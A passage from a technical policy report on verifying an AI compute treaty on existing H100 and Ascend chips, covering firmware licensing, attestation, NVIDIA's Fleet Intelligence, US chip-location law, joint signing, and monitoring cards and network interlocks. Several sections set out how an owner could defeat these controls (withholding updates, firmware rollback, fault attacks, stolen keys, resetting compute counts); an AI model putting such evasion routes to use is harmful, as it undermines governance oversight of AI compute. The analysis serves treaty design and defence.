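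A licence counted in cycles also has no fixed end date. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which is far more than 10^15 operations, because an H100 does several hundred thousand operations per cycle. NVIDIA's product brief for the PCIe H100 lists a base clock of 1,125 megahertz and a boost clock of 1,755. The example licence would last 10.3 days at the lower speed and 6.6 at the higher. An owner who switched the chip off could keep a stored licence for years. A module with its own clock could add an expiry date to each permission.

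Short licences make interruptions more frequent. Suppose one renewal in 100,000 fails for technical reasons. A cluster of 10,000 chips would then have a failure in about one round of renewals out of ten. That is about one failure every ten months with monthly licences, or every ten days with daily ones. A single missing chip can stop a large training job. Modules that answer locally and retry would reduce failures, so short permissions would be more practical with them than with licences sent by a regulator.

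### What H100s and Ascends can support

Public documents cover the H100 much better than the Ascend 910 series. The table shows what each step requires and how far those documents support it.

| Step | What the chip needs | H100 | Ascend 910B and 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the update | A route open to the owner | Yes | Yes |
| Reject unsigned firmware | The maker's key in fixed memory | Yes | Likely, but Huawei's clearest documents concern other chips in the server |
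| Reject old firmware | A stored minimum version | Yes, with unclear extent | Unknown |
| Challenge one module | Random numbers and signature checks | Very likely | Unknown |
| Measure use | A clock counter | Yes | Yes |
| Record used licences | Spare one-way memory | Amount unknown | Unknown |
| Slow or stop | Firmware that controls the chip's operation | Very likely | Likely |
| Prove the update | A protected signing key | Yes, in confidential computing mode | Available on Huawei's platform, uncertain for older chips |

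On the H100, the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small controller on the chip, seems a natural place for the pairing code. According to Gu and colleagues, it handles initialisation and resource management, and Petrie and Aarne cite a description of it as having access to everything in the GPU. But NVIDIA usually ships the GSP's main firmware with the driver, which loads it from the host's memory at start-up. An owner could therefore avoid the pairing code by installing an older driver, whose firmware also has a valid signature. Enforcing a minimum version only for the start-up firmware on the board would not prevent this. Either the controller that checks the GSP's firmware must also check its version, or the start-up firmware must do the gating. On the PCIe card, the memory that stores the start-up firmware holds only one megabyte, including the existing code.

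The evidence for rollback protection comes mainly from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, another version of the chip. According to the brief, as quoted by Petrie, a separate checking chip on the board provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Petrie infers that the H100 must have secure memory to store a minimum version number. The location of that memory matters because an owner can replace a separate chip more easily than a part of the GPU.

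During a shortage of the CEC chips that check firmware, NVIDIA began to sell some cards without them, including a version of the A100. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, those cards still have secure boot and rollback protection. These protections therefore did not depend on the separate chip in the Ampere generation, and the same is probably true of the H100. The cards do lack firmware attestation and key revocation, so a verifier could not confirm an update on them as it could on cards with the chip. An inventory would have to record part numbers as well as models, because not every A100 has the chip.

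The H100 probably has everything it needs to challenge a module. Each chip has a unique private key in its fuses, and its controllers already check signatures. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe an exchange in which the driver and the GPU agree on a secret key by the Diffie-Hellman method. This method normally requires fresh random numbers on both sides, so the GPU can probably generate them. Today the host challenges the GPU, and a pairing update would have to make the GPU challenge a module. Gu and colleagues found the functions of these controllers largely undocumented, so only NVIDIA can say how much work that would take.

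Installing firmware on the Ascend 910B is simple. Owners download the driver and firmware from Huawei as separate packages and install them, according to a Chinese community guide, *华为昇腾910B上用Kubernetes(K8s)部署LLM(Qwen3-32B)的详细步骤*. Huawei's Ascend Cert tool checks the signatures on software packages and updates the list of revoked certificates. But checking a downloaded package doesn't show that the chip itself would reject altered firmware when it starts.

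Huawei builds one-way memory into at least some Ascend products. Its *efuse-tool工具介绍* describes a tool that lets the owner of a small developer kit burn certain fuses, and warns that the change is permanent. The kit uses the Ascend 310B, a chip for small devices, and the 910 series may work differently. Huawei's documents are clearer about other parts of an Ascend server. According to its *Hardware RoT*, the management controllers and Kunpeng processors have root keys in fuses, and the Kunpeng processors also support a device identity.

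The gate could therefore go in the management controller instead. The controller powers up before the rest of the server and could keep the server off until a module gave permission. This would control the server rather than the accelerators, which the owner could move to a different machine. To gate the accelerators themselves, a programme would need Huawei to disclose whether the 910B and 910C store a minimum firmware version, and how many spare fuses they have.

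### How the update can fail

The simplest way to defeat the update is never to install it. Old firmware does not expire. Owners have some reason to update, since NVIDIA's new software releases often require recent firmware. For example, NVIDIA requires firmware version 1.7.0 or later to run its confidential computing mode across all eight GPUs of a server. But an owner satisfied with today's software can skip new releases.

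An owner may also install the update without raising the minimum version, and later return to the old firmware. Raising the minimum blocks only the versions below it, so if the maker signs a release with a serious flaw, every chip whose minimum is at or below that release can still run it. The maker then has to fix the flaw, and the verifier has to make sure that every owner raises the minimum again. If the chip records licences in the same fuses, each increase may leave less room for them.

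Someone with access to the board can replace the memory that holds the firmware. If secure boot and rollback protection work, this attack succeeds only if the chip uses something in that memory without checking both who signed it and whether it is current. One example is a record of used licences stored in ordinary flash.

The owner may instead tamper with the chip while it runs, for instance by interfering with the signals the usage meter relies on. Petrie suggests comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree, and tying the usage check to operations the chip must perform often.

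The owner can also attack the start-up check physically. NVIDIA says it had already added countermeasures against induced faults in generations before the H100. Petrie argues mainly that a delicate attack with expensive equipment may work on one chip but be unreliable across thousands. This is less reassuring about states than about smugglers. Suppose a state developed a method that let one technician bypass the check on one chip per day. Fifty technicians could unlock 1,000 H100s in 20 days, and those chips could perform 10^24 operations in the following 29 days.

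A stolen signing key would be worse, because it would work on every chip. Anyone with the verifier's key could issue valid licences, and anyone with the maker's key could sign firmware that doesn't require one. Petrie proposes requiring several regulators to sign each licence, for instance two thirds of an approved group. The maker would need similar protection for its own key, including against an employee who secretly adds a back door to a release.

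### Attestation as proof of the update

A verifier can detect the first two of these problems, a missing update and a return to old firmware, by querying the chips. On an H100, the verifier sends the chip a random number and receives a signed report with 64 records, which contain cryptographic fingerprints of the firmware and settings. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives its signing key from a secret in its fuses and from the firmware itself, and a chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA. The verifier compares the fingerprints with NVIDIA's list of approved values. If a declared chip reports old firmware or gives no valid report, an explanation or an on-site inspection is needed. The check is automatic, so it can cover every declared H100 instead of a sample.

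A report of this kind shows which firmware is running now, but not necessarily whether the chip would reject the old version later. Petrie therefore wants the report to include the stored minimum version, and hopes that makers can add it if it is missing. Otherwise, the verifier would have to repeat the check at unpredictable times. A matching fingerprint also shows only that NVIDIA approved the firmware version. To know that this version stops when it lacks permission, the verifier has to examine the code, which may be difficult because NVIDIA encrypts some of its firmware.

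The owner also has to switch on confidential computing, which requires a suitable host processor. In the early version, encryption limited transfers between the host and the GPU to about 4 gigabytes per second, while the PCIe link can carry 64 in each direction. The GPU computes as fast as before, but jobs that move a lot of data slow down. Owners may agree to turn the mode on just for a short check, but this again proves the chip's state only at that moment. A data centre without an internet connection can run the check locally, though its list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

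All of this assumes that the chip protects its keys and its start-up process. Baker and colleagues describe the record of such protections as "mixed at best". They cite failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA, and a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a key-protection component with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained.

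Some evidence suggests that device security can be improved. Breaking the start-up protection of iPhones was common in the early and mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. Petrie and Aarne add that NVIDIA appears to have formally verified the security logic on its small controllers, that is, proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Still, Baker and colleagues think the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be robust. They point out that makers gain more from speed and early release than from security, that leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, and that NVIDIA had no programme to pay outsiders for finding flaws.

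Attacks published since then support their caution. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University presented TEE.fail, which uses a device on a server's memory connection to extract secrets from Intel's and AMD's confidential computing systems. SecurityWeek reports that two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. The researchers also showed that TEE.fail breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on a protected virtual machine on the host processor. Intel (2025) replied that its technology still does not promise to resist such physical attacks, but a treaty verifier has to expect them.

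TEE.fail extracts keys from the host processor but, as far as these accounts show, not from the GPU. A verifier that sends its own random number and checks the GPU's signature should therefore still learn which firmware that GPU is running. But it can no longer rely on the host's evidence about the job, or about whether the GPU that signed the report is the one doing the work. The attack therefore weakens software records of training runs more than it weakens attestation as proof of a firmware update.

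Getting the key out of the GPU would be harder. Gu and colleagues note that opening the chip's package to probe it is difficult and likely to destroy the silicon. A prover that cheats covertly would also have to account for the chips it ruined. A prover that has openly left the treaty can accept those losses and work on its chips undisturbed. Pairing would then delay it for as long as it takes to develop an attack and apply it to enough chips. Baker and colleagues say that if secure boot can't prevent tampering altogether, it must at least show signs of tampering, and random inspections must look for them. Existing H100s would need seals or casings to show those signs.

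The maker can fix a flaw in ordinary firmware with another update, but cannot change the program permanently written into the chip at the factory. Anyone who knows how to exploit a flaw in that program can get past every later update. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They see more promise in devices outside the chip, because designers can put security ahead of speed and a verifier can replace the devices without replacing the accelerators.

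## Whether makers and governments would supply and accept the updates

An H100 runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, and an Ascend probably runs only firmware signed by Huawei, so a pairing update depends on whether the two companies will sign it. It depends as much on the US and Chinese governments, because each can stop its own company from supplying an update and can tell owners in its own country not to install one from the other country.

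### Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that reports on chips in the field. It announced the service in December 2025. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server's host processor. According to NVIDIA's technical introduction, the agent measures power draw, temperature, how busy the GPU and its memory are, the condition of the NVLink and network connections, hardware errors, and driver and firmware versions. It sends these readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can see its whole fleet grouped by site. The agent changes nothing on the server, and NVIDIA publishes the source code so that customers can check this.

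Fleet Intelligence can also use attestation, daily or on demand, to check that a GPU is running approved firmware. NVIDIA's servers evaluate the result, and the customer sees a pass or a fail. Attestation works on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 can run the service's agent but not the attestation, probably because an H100 attests only in confidential computing mode, while the service checks GPUs with that mode off.

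At launch, NVIDIA told Wccftech that customers could opt in and that the software helps to show which country a chip is in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location from server data and communication delay. The delay puts an upper limit on distance because signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply within a 5-millisecond round trip, whatever replied is at most 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it look nearer only if another machine replies in its place. Requiring a signature from a key inside the chip would expose the substitute, which is one reason the missing attestation on Hopper matters.

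Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of this kind of timing at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres. The same article warns that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

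NVIDIA began to make its Fleet Intelligence service compulsory in November 2026. Early that month, it told computing providers in Southeast Asia to register if they wanted to become official NVIDIA partners, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg). On 30 November, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. These companies would use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites. Voltgrid News points out that NVIDIA did not say when the requirement starts, which GPU models it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses.

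The service covered more than 100,000 GPUs at that point. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will have sold more than 12 million chips of the Hopper generation or later by the end of 2026, so a year of mostly voluntary adoption reached less than one percent of them. Coverage should rise now that NVIDIA can make future supply conditional on using the service, but owners who do not expect to buy from NVIDIA again would still have little reason to use it.

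Fleet Intelligence shows that a maker can get new monitoring software onto servers it sold years ago. It is much weaker evidence that owners would accept a pairing update. An owner can delete the Fleet Intelligence agent and keep using the GPU, but couldn't remove a pairing update that has rollback protection. Owners do install new Hopper firmware, but NVIDIA's ordinary releases give them fixes and new features.

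A treaty module would also have to satisfy a party that trusts neither the owner nor the maker. Fleet Intelligence sends its data to NVIDIA, an American company, which decides whether a chip has passed, and its agent runs on a processor the owner controls. The software can show that a GPU is busy and roughly where it is, but not whether the job is a forbidden training run. NVIDIA describes it as purely observational, and 3DTested notes that the company could not use it to switch off a GPU found in China.

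### The dispute over the H20

China had objected to location features before Fleet Intelligence existed. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after NVIDIA announced that it would resume H20 sales to China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. In its public notice, the regulator wrote that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents. The notice contained no technical evidence of a backdoor.

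NVIDIA denied it at once, and on 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Reber wrote that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have such features, which answered Washington as well as Beijing. He argued mainly that a built-in control creates a single point of failure, because hackers and hostile states can use it too. His example was the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have security flaws. He also rejected the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because those are optional software features that the user controls, while he considered a hardware kill switch a permanent flaw.

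Outsiders cannot settle this dispute by looking for a shutdown function in today's firmware, because the company that signs the firmware could add one in a later release. A Chinese owner who takes the regulator's warning seriously therefore has a reason to refuse every future update, including one that a treaty requires.

Reber's argument is also relevant to pairing. The owner would know about a pairing update and install it deliberately, so it would not be a backdoor in the usual sense. But it would be a control that the owner cannot remove and that anyone who stole the verifier's key could abuse. Joint signatures on each permission would reduce that risk, as would Baker and colleagues' variant, in which no foreign government holds an off switch.

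Fleet Intelligence at first stayed within the limits Reber had set, as visible software that customers chose to install. The November requirement makes installing it a condition of doing business for some customers. NVIDIA has still not publicly offered firmware that would let an outsider stop a chip, but it might if the law demanded it. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang said that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA must comply fully (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also promised to share information with the US government to fight smuggling, which is unlikely to reassure the Chinese regulator.

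### American rules on chip location

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify where advanced chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government itself only about $12 million through 2031.

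The act is one of three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. Another of the bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the package, and its leaders expected to release the text within days.

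In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a detailed version of the act, which may differ from the final one, as an amendment to the House defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a regular statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, a location check using timed signals, or another method that gives the department enough confidence. The department could therefore carry out the law without any firmware changes.

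In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the location-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing from them in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. But the company's decision three weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad suggests that it considers at least a basic location check practical.

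The amendment would cover only some of the chips already sold. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An H100 that stays with the same owner in Malaysia for the same use would not trigger it, but a sale to another Malaysian company probably would. A separate clause lets the department verify the location and ownership of exported chips and keep a record of them. Nothing in that clause limits it to exports after the law takes effect, so it might cover older chips too. The amendment excludes chips inside the United States, which are a large part of the fleet that a treaty would have to cover.

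The amendment also does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (a limit on where a chip will work) or physical changes to hardware. It does not ban these measures, but a government that wanted gating firmware would need a different legal basis.

Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the law would also be slow. The first version gave the department 180 days to require basic mechanisms, and the committee's version gives it a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. If the law took effect at the end of 2026, they might arrive at the end of 2030, when few H100s may still be running. Rehman also wants the record of chip locations to be mandatory, because treaty verifiers could use it later. Such a record would help with the inventory even if the law never led to any firmware updates.

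A rule already in force also relies on control over supply. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data centre that provides large amounts of computing to customers in countries that may not buy the chips, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The government can attach conditions to the next shipment, but this gives it little influence over an owner who needs no more chips.

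### Huawei and Beijing

Huawei controls Ascend firmware as NVIDIA controls the H100's, but it does not appear to have said publicly whether it would sign an update that responds to a foreign verifier. In practice, the Chinese government would decide. It would have to let Huawei give foreigners the details of chip start-up that the company's public documents leave out, and explain how the company protects its signing keys. Huawei could object in good faith that these details would also help attackers and competitors.

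The Chinese government would have to let data centres in China send signed reports to an outside body. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty body might not count as such an agency, but few companies would risk sending it reports without explicit permission. Data centres that serve the armed forces or the security services would be even harder to include.

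In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C chips anywhere in the world might violate American export controls, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. American engineers who fitted modules to these chips, or helped Huawei test the firmware, might therefore also need a licence from the US government.

Even with all these permissions, a verifier would fear that the maker had left a way around the restriction, and an owner would fear that the maker had added something harmful. Huawei and the owners of Ascends in China are on the same side, so in that case the doubt would be mostly the American verifier's. Huawei could sign firmware that obeys the module in every test but ignores it after a secret command. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, so the verifier could not rely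 on Huawei to refuse a government request for such firmware. A Chinese verifier would have the same doubt about updates to H100s in the United States.

Chinese companies legally bought roughly two million NVIDIA chips. An American verifier might accept NVIDIA's signature on them, but their owners would fear a hidden shutdown command or a leak of information about their work.

### Ways to share control of the signature

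The least drastic remedy is for the maker to let both sides read the update's source code. The maker could still sign something different, so the reviewers also have to compile the code themselves and confirm that the result is identical to the signed file. To do this, they need the maker to provide its compilers and build settings and to decrypt any firmware it normally encrypts.

Huawei has been through a review of this kind. From 2010 it paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearance examined its telecoms equipment. In 2019, the centre's oversight board reported that it could offer only limited assurance about the equipment, and that Huawei's way of building software still prevented the centre from confirming in general that the code it had read was the code in use. British officials attributed the defects they found to poor engineering rather than to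 interference by the Chinese state. Huawei's case shows that a maker will open its code when an important market depends on it, but that nine years of access may not be enough if the builds are not reproducible. A pairing update should be much smaller than a telecoms product, but reviewers would also have to examine the existing firmware around it.

*Joint signing* would stop the maker from releasing an update alone. In the simple version, the maker signs a first piece of firmware that loads nothing without a second signature from the other side. This can work on existing chips because the first piece still carries the maker's signature, which the fixed start-up program checks for. But the maker could sign another first piece that doesn't require the second signature. This version can't prevent that, though attestation would expose the change on chips that support it.

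A stronger version divides the signing key. With threshold signatures, each party holds a share of the private key, and they must work together to produce a valid signature. The result looks like any other signature, so the chip needs no new checking code. But the maker has held the whole key for years and cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy. The parties would have to create a new key together, make the chip accept it and permanently revoke the old ones. NVIDIA advertises key revocation on some Hopper cards, but its public documents do not show whether the GPU itself has room for a new key. Only Huawei knows whether its Ascend chips do.

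A second signature would also catch mistakes. In March 2021 NVIDIA accidentally published a driver that removed the cryptocurrency mining limit from one of its gaming cards. An error like that in a pairing scheme could free many chips at once.

*Transfer of approval keys* can refer to either of two keys. The first approves modules and licences, as in the pairing procedure. If a verifier or a joint body holds only this key, the maker gives up little because it keeps control of its firmware. The second key signs the firmware itself. Its new holder could repair or change the restrictions without the maker, but could also put malicious code on every chip of that model, including those of customers outside the treaty. NVIDIA and Huawei would both have strong reasons to refuse to hand over this second key.

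| Remedy | What the maker has to do | What remains in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | Disclose the code, compilers and build settings | Deliberate flaws that look like mistakes, and flaws in the silicon |
| Second signature checked by firmware | Sign a first piece of firmware that demands it | Whether the maker will later sign one that doesn't |
| New signing key in shares | Create it jointly and revoke all older keys | Whether existing chips can accept a new key |
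| Transfer of the permission key | Put another body's public key in the firmware | Whether the firmware obeys it |
| Transfer of the firmware-signing key | Give up sole control of its firmware | Whether the maker kept a copy, and what the new holder will sign |

Source review with reproducible builds, combined with a jointly held permission key, requires the least from the makers and probably needs no special chip features. It would address most of an owner's fears about a single update if the owner's government took part in the review. It would help a verifier less, because the verifier also has to know that the reviewed version is still running a month later. Confirming this on Ascend chips without reliable attestation would require inspections.

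### Owners without the maker's support

Some owners could not get an update through normal channels even if the maker had signed it. NVIDIA told the Financial Times in July 2025 that it services and supports only authorised products, which excludes smuggled servers. Later export controls may also restrict the help available to owners in China who bought A100s and H800s legally.

A signed firmware file works without a support contract, so the maker could publish it or give it to the verifier to bring to the site. The maker would still have to open its attestation service to these chips or let the verifier run a copy of it, and someone would have to repair or replace the boards that failed during the update. For NVIDIA chips, the US government would have to authorise this help, since its export rules restrict servicing chips that reached their owners illegally.

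These owners also have less reason to cooperate. They already manage without the maker's new releases, and NVIDIA can't threaten to withhold chips they aren't allowed to buy. A treaty could instead offer them incentives such as repairs, spare parts and legal status for chips they enrol, but Congress might refuse because this would reward past smuggling.

Some of the smaller Chinese chip companies may also go bankrupt while their chips are still in use. If a bankrupt company's signing key is lost, nobody can update its chips again. States could require makers to leave a copy of the key and the source code with a trusted third party in advance. Without such a copy, a verifier can use only devices that need no change to the chip's firmware.

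## Attaching monitoring devices to existing servers

A verifier can add hardware to the server around the chip without the chipmaker's help. Petrie and Aarne consider four places for it: a spare PCIe slot, the network card, the management module and the power supply. None of these requires new firmware on the accelerator. Without new firmware, however, most of these devices can only monitor, and something else, such as a sealed enclosure, has to keep them in place.

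How much a device can monitor depends on which of the chip's connections it can reach. The table compares the connections of an H100. The last column gives Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of the computing power needed to encrypt all the data on each connection, as a share of the H100's own capacity.

| Connection | Peak rate | Time to fill a 1-terabyte drive | Computing needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|---|
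| Chip to its memory | about 3,000 GB/s | 0.3 seconds | 11% |
| Chip to other chips in the server (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 1.1 seconds | 3% |
| Chip to everything else (PCIe) | 128 GB/s | 8 seconds | 0.5% |

A third party can realistically reach only the PCIe connection. The memory shares a package with the chip, and NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology. Baker and colleagues conclude that tapping the memory connection or NVLink would be very difficult, because it would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the server. Devices between servers handle around 100 gigabytes per second and follow more open standards. Even there, a device can't store all the data, so it has to take random samples or analyse the data as it passes.

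### A card that reads the chip's memory

To install a memory-reading card, a technician shuts the server down, plugs the card into a free PCIe slot and loads a driver. Petrie and Aarne note that each tray of NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack that links 72 Blackwell GPUs, has eight slots for PCIe drives, and owners may not use all of them. NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA feature already lets other companies' devices read an H100's memory directly. The card's driver calls NVIDIA's driver, which locks a region of GPU memory and returns its addresses. The card then reads from those addresses without involving the host processor.

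The memory holds the model's weights and intermediate results, so this card could collect the most detailed evidence of the four devices. In one scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the card copies the memory at random moments and keeps only a hash of each copy, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. At an audit, the owner produces copies that match the hashes, together with the code and training data that led from one copy to the next. A more powerful card could also repeat a sample of the chip's calculations. A Blackwell chip has 192 identical computing blocks, so checking one block's work takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

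The speed of the PCIe connection limits what the card can copy. PCIe carries 64 gigabytes per second in each direction, so reading all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory takes at least 1.25 seconds. In that time the chip can move 3.75 terabytes to and from its memory, nearly 50 times the memory's capacity. A copy made while a job is running would therefore mix values from many moments. The owner could pause the job for each copy, which would take up little computing time if it happened a few times a day. Without pauses, the card could check only small regions.

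The bigger weakness is that the owner controls the software that supplies the addresses, and could direct the card to a harmless copy of some other job. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated owner might alter one of the several components that carry the card's requests to the GPU, so that it returns false data. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode would make such tampering harder, but it currently blocks this kind of reading altogether.

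Baker and colleagues suggest a test that a network device could run, and a memory card could use the same test. The device sends the machine enough random data to fill its memory, then requests it back. If all of it returns, the memory had no room for a hidden job. On an H100 server, the owner could cheat by keeping the random data in the host's ordinary memory. A DGX H100 has two terabytes of this memory, compared with 640 gigabytes on its eight GPUs. The test would have to fill both kinds of memory at once, and the owner would have to stop the server's work each time.

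A memory card has no orderly way to stop a job, but owners would still worry about it because a device that can read the weights could also leak them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, open design. The prover would scan the devices and take apart a random sample of them. The devices would have no internet connection and would release only an agreed amount of data. For the Ascend 910 series, Huawei would first have to provide and document a similar way for other companies' devices to read the memory.

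### A network card as an interlock

An *interlock* is a module that data must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for third parties to build one. Amazon has done something similar for its own purposes. Its Nitro cards handle security-sensitive work outside the host processor to isolate customers from one another, and Amazon also replaces NVIDIA's network cards with its own in NVL72 racks.

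Installing monitoring devices in a DGX H100 requires replacing all ten of its network devices. NVIDIA uses custom boards for the eight that carry traffic to other servers, while many other companies' H100 servers use ordinary cards that a technician can swap. Installers also have to block the other ways data could leave the server, including the management port, USB ports, removable drives and unused slots. Large cloud companies have built their own systems for encrypting traffic and managing their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect replacing these to be possible but costly.

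Much of the necessary hardware exists. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card handles 100 gigabytes per second and has both programmable processors and encryption circuits. But reprogramming it would again require NVIDIA's cooperation, so a verifier without that cooperation needs a card from another source. *SCENIC* (2026) describes a programmable card that a server treats as an ordinary network card, and whose programs can access NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. This card has two of the abilities that an interlock needs, although its designers did not build it for verification.

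Unlike a memory card, an interlock can block communication between machines. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the owner first declares which machines will work together as a group. Each interlock looks up the public keys of the machines in the group, or requests them from an outside body that has to approve the group. It then creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to those machines. A machine outside the group may receive the data but can't read it. This lets a verifier limit how many servers take part in one training run. The system depends on every interlock in the group being secure, because an attacker who breaks into one obtains the keys of all the machines that send data to it.

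An interlock could instead limit the rate of traffic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection can carry the text a model writes for its users, but not the gradients (corrections to the weights) that machines exchange during training. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of 16-bit gradients is 20 gigabytes, which would take more than five hours to send at 1 megabyte per second. Enforcing the limit requires no access to the owner's code. The limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange compressed updates a few times a day, and Scher and Thiergart expect progress in such methods to make verification harder.

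Petrie and Aarne also show how interlocks could add up the computation used to train a model across many machines. Each interlock starts at zero after a power cut has cleared the accelerator's memory, then keeps a list of machines and the number of operations each has performed. It attaches this list to all outgoing data. The receiving interlock merges the list with its own, keeping the higher figure for each machine. Separate figures prevent the double counting that would occur with a single running total. For example, if one machine does 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which does 1,000 and sends the answer back, the first would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. A list covering a million machines takes up only about 30 megabytes.

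The owner could try to reset the count by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back as "new data". The interlock can prevent this by requiring an auditor's signature on incoming data or by delaying it. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a delay of three months before each restart, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

A network card can't measure the operations inside its own server, so another source has to supply that figure. The GPUs have performance counters, but those are part of the owner's hardware. The safest assumption would be that every chip ran at full speed whenever the server was on. For a server running at 40 percent utilisation, the interlock would count 2.5 times as many operations as the server performed, and a treaty would have to allow for the overcount.

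In Petrie and Aarne's report, an ideal interlock controls the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. Even a well-protected network card falls short of this, because instructions in an H100 server come from the Intel processors over PCIe without passing through the card. The owner can also encrypt data before it reaches the card, leaving visible only how much the server sends, when, and to whom. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could share the encryption keys with chips that it oversees itself, or leave such encryption off.

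### The work that stays inside one server

Eight H100s training a model together in one server can exchange all their gradients over NVLink. NVLink has about seven times the capacity of PCIe, so programmers already use it for the heaviest traffic. A job that fits in the server and reads its training data from local drives may send nothing over the network until it finishes.

At 40 percent utilisation, eight H100s perform 8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 2.5 × 10^22 operations over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per word fragment, this is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 600 billion word fragments. It is 2.5 percent of the 10^24 operations allowed by the strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and 0.025 percent of a limit of 10^26.

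The blind spot is therefore small for a treaty that limits the size of training runs. It matters more if the treaty also restricts what people do with existing models. Adapting a published model to a forbidden purpose usually takes far less computation than training it, and one server has enough memory to run a model with several hundred billion parameters.

Forty such servers could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, but to produce one model they would have to combine their results. If they did so once a day, each might send 20 gigabytes, which takes 0.2 seconds at 100 gigabytes per second. A device that records short random samples of traffic could easily miss this transfer, but an interlock that attaches its list to everything it sends would not, provided the owner had no other way to move the data. Someone could defeat the interlock by carrying a drive from one server to the next, so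 cameras and searches are still necessary.

The blind spot grows with the number of chips that connect directly to each other. NVLink joins 72 chips in an NVL72. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, uses its own high-speed network to join 384 Ascend 910Cs, which have a combined speed of about 300 petaFLOPS at 16-bit precision. The table assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout and counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s.

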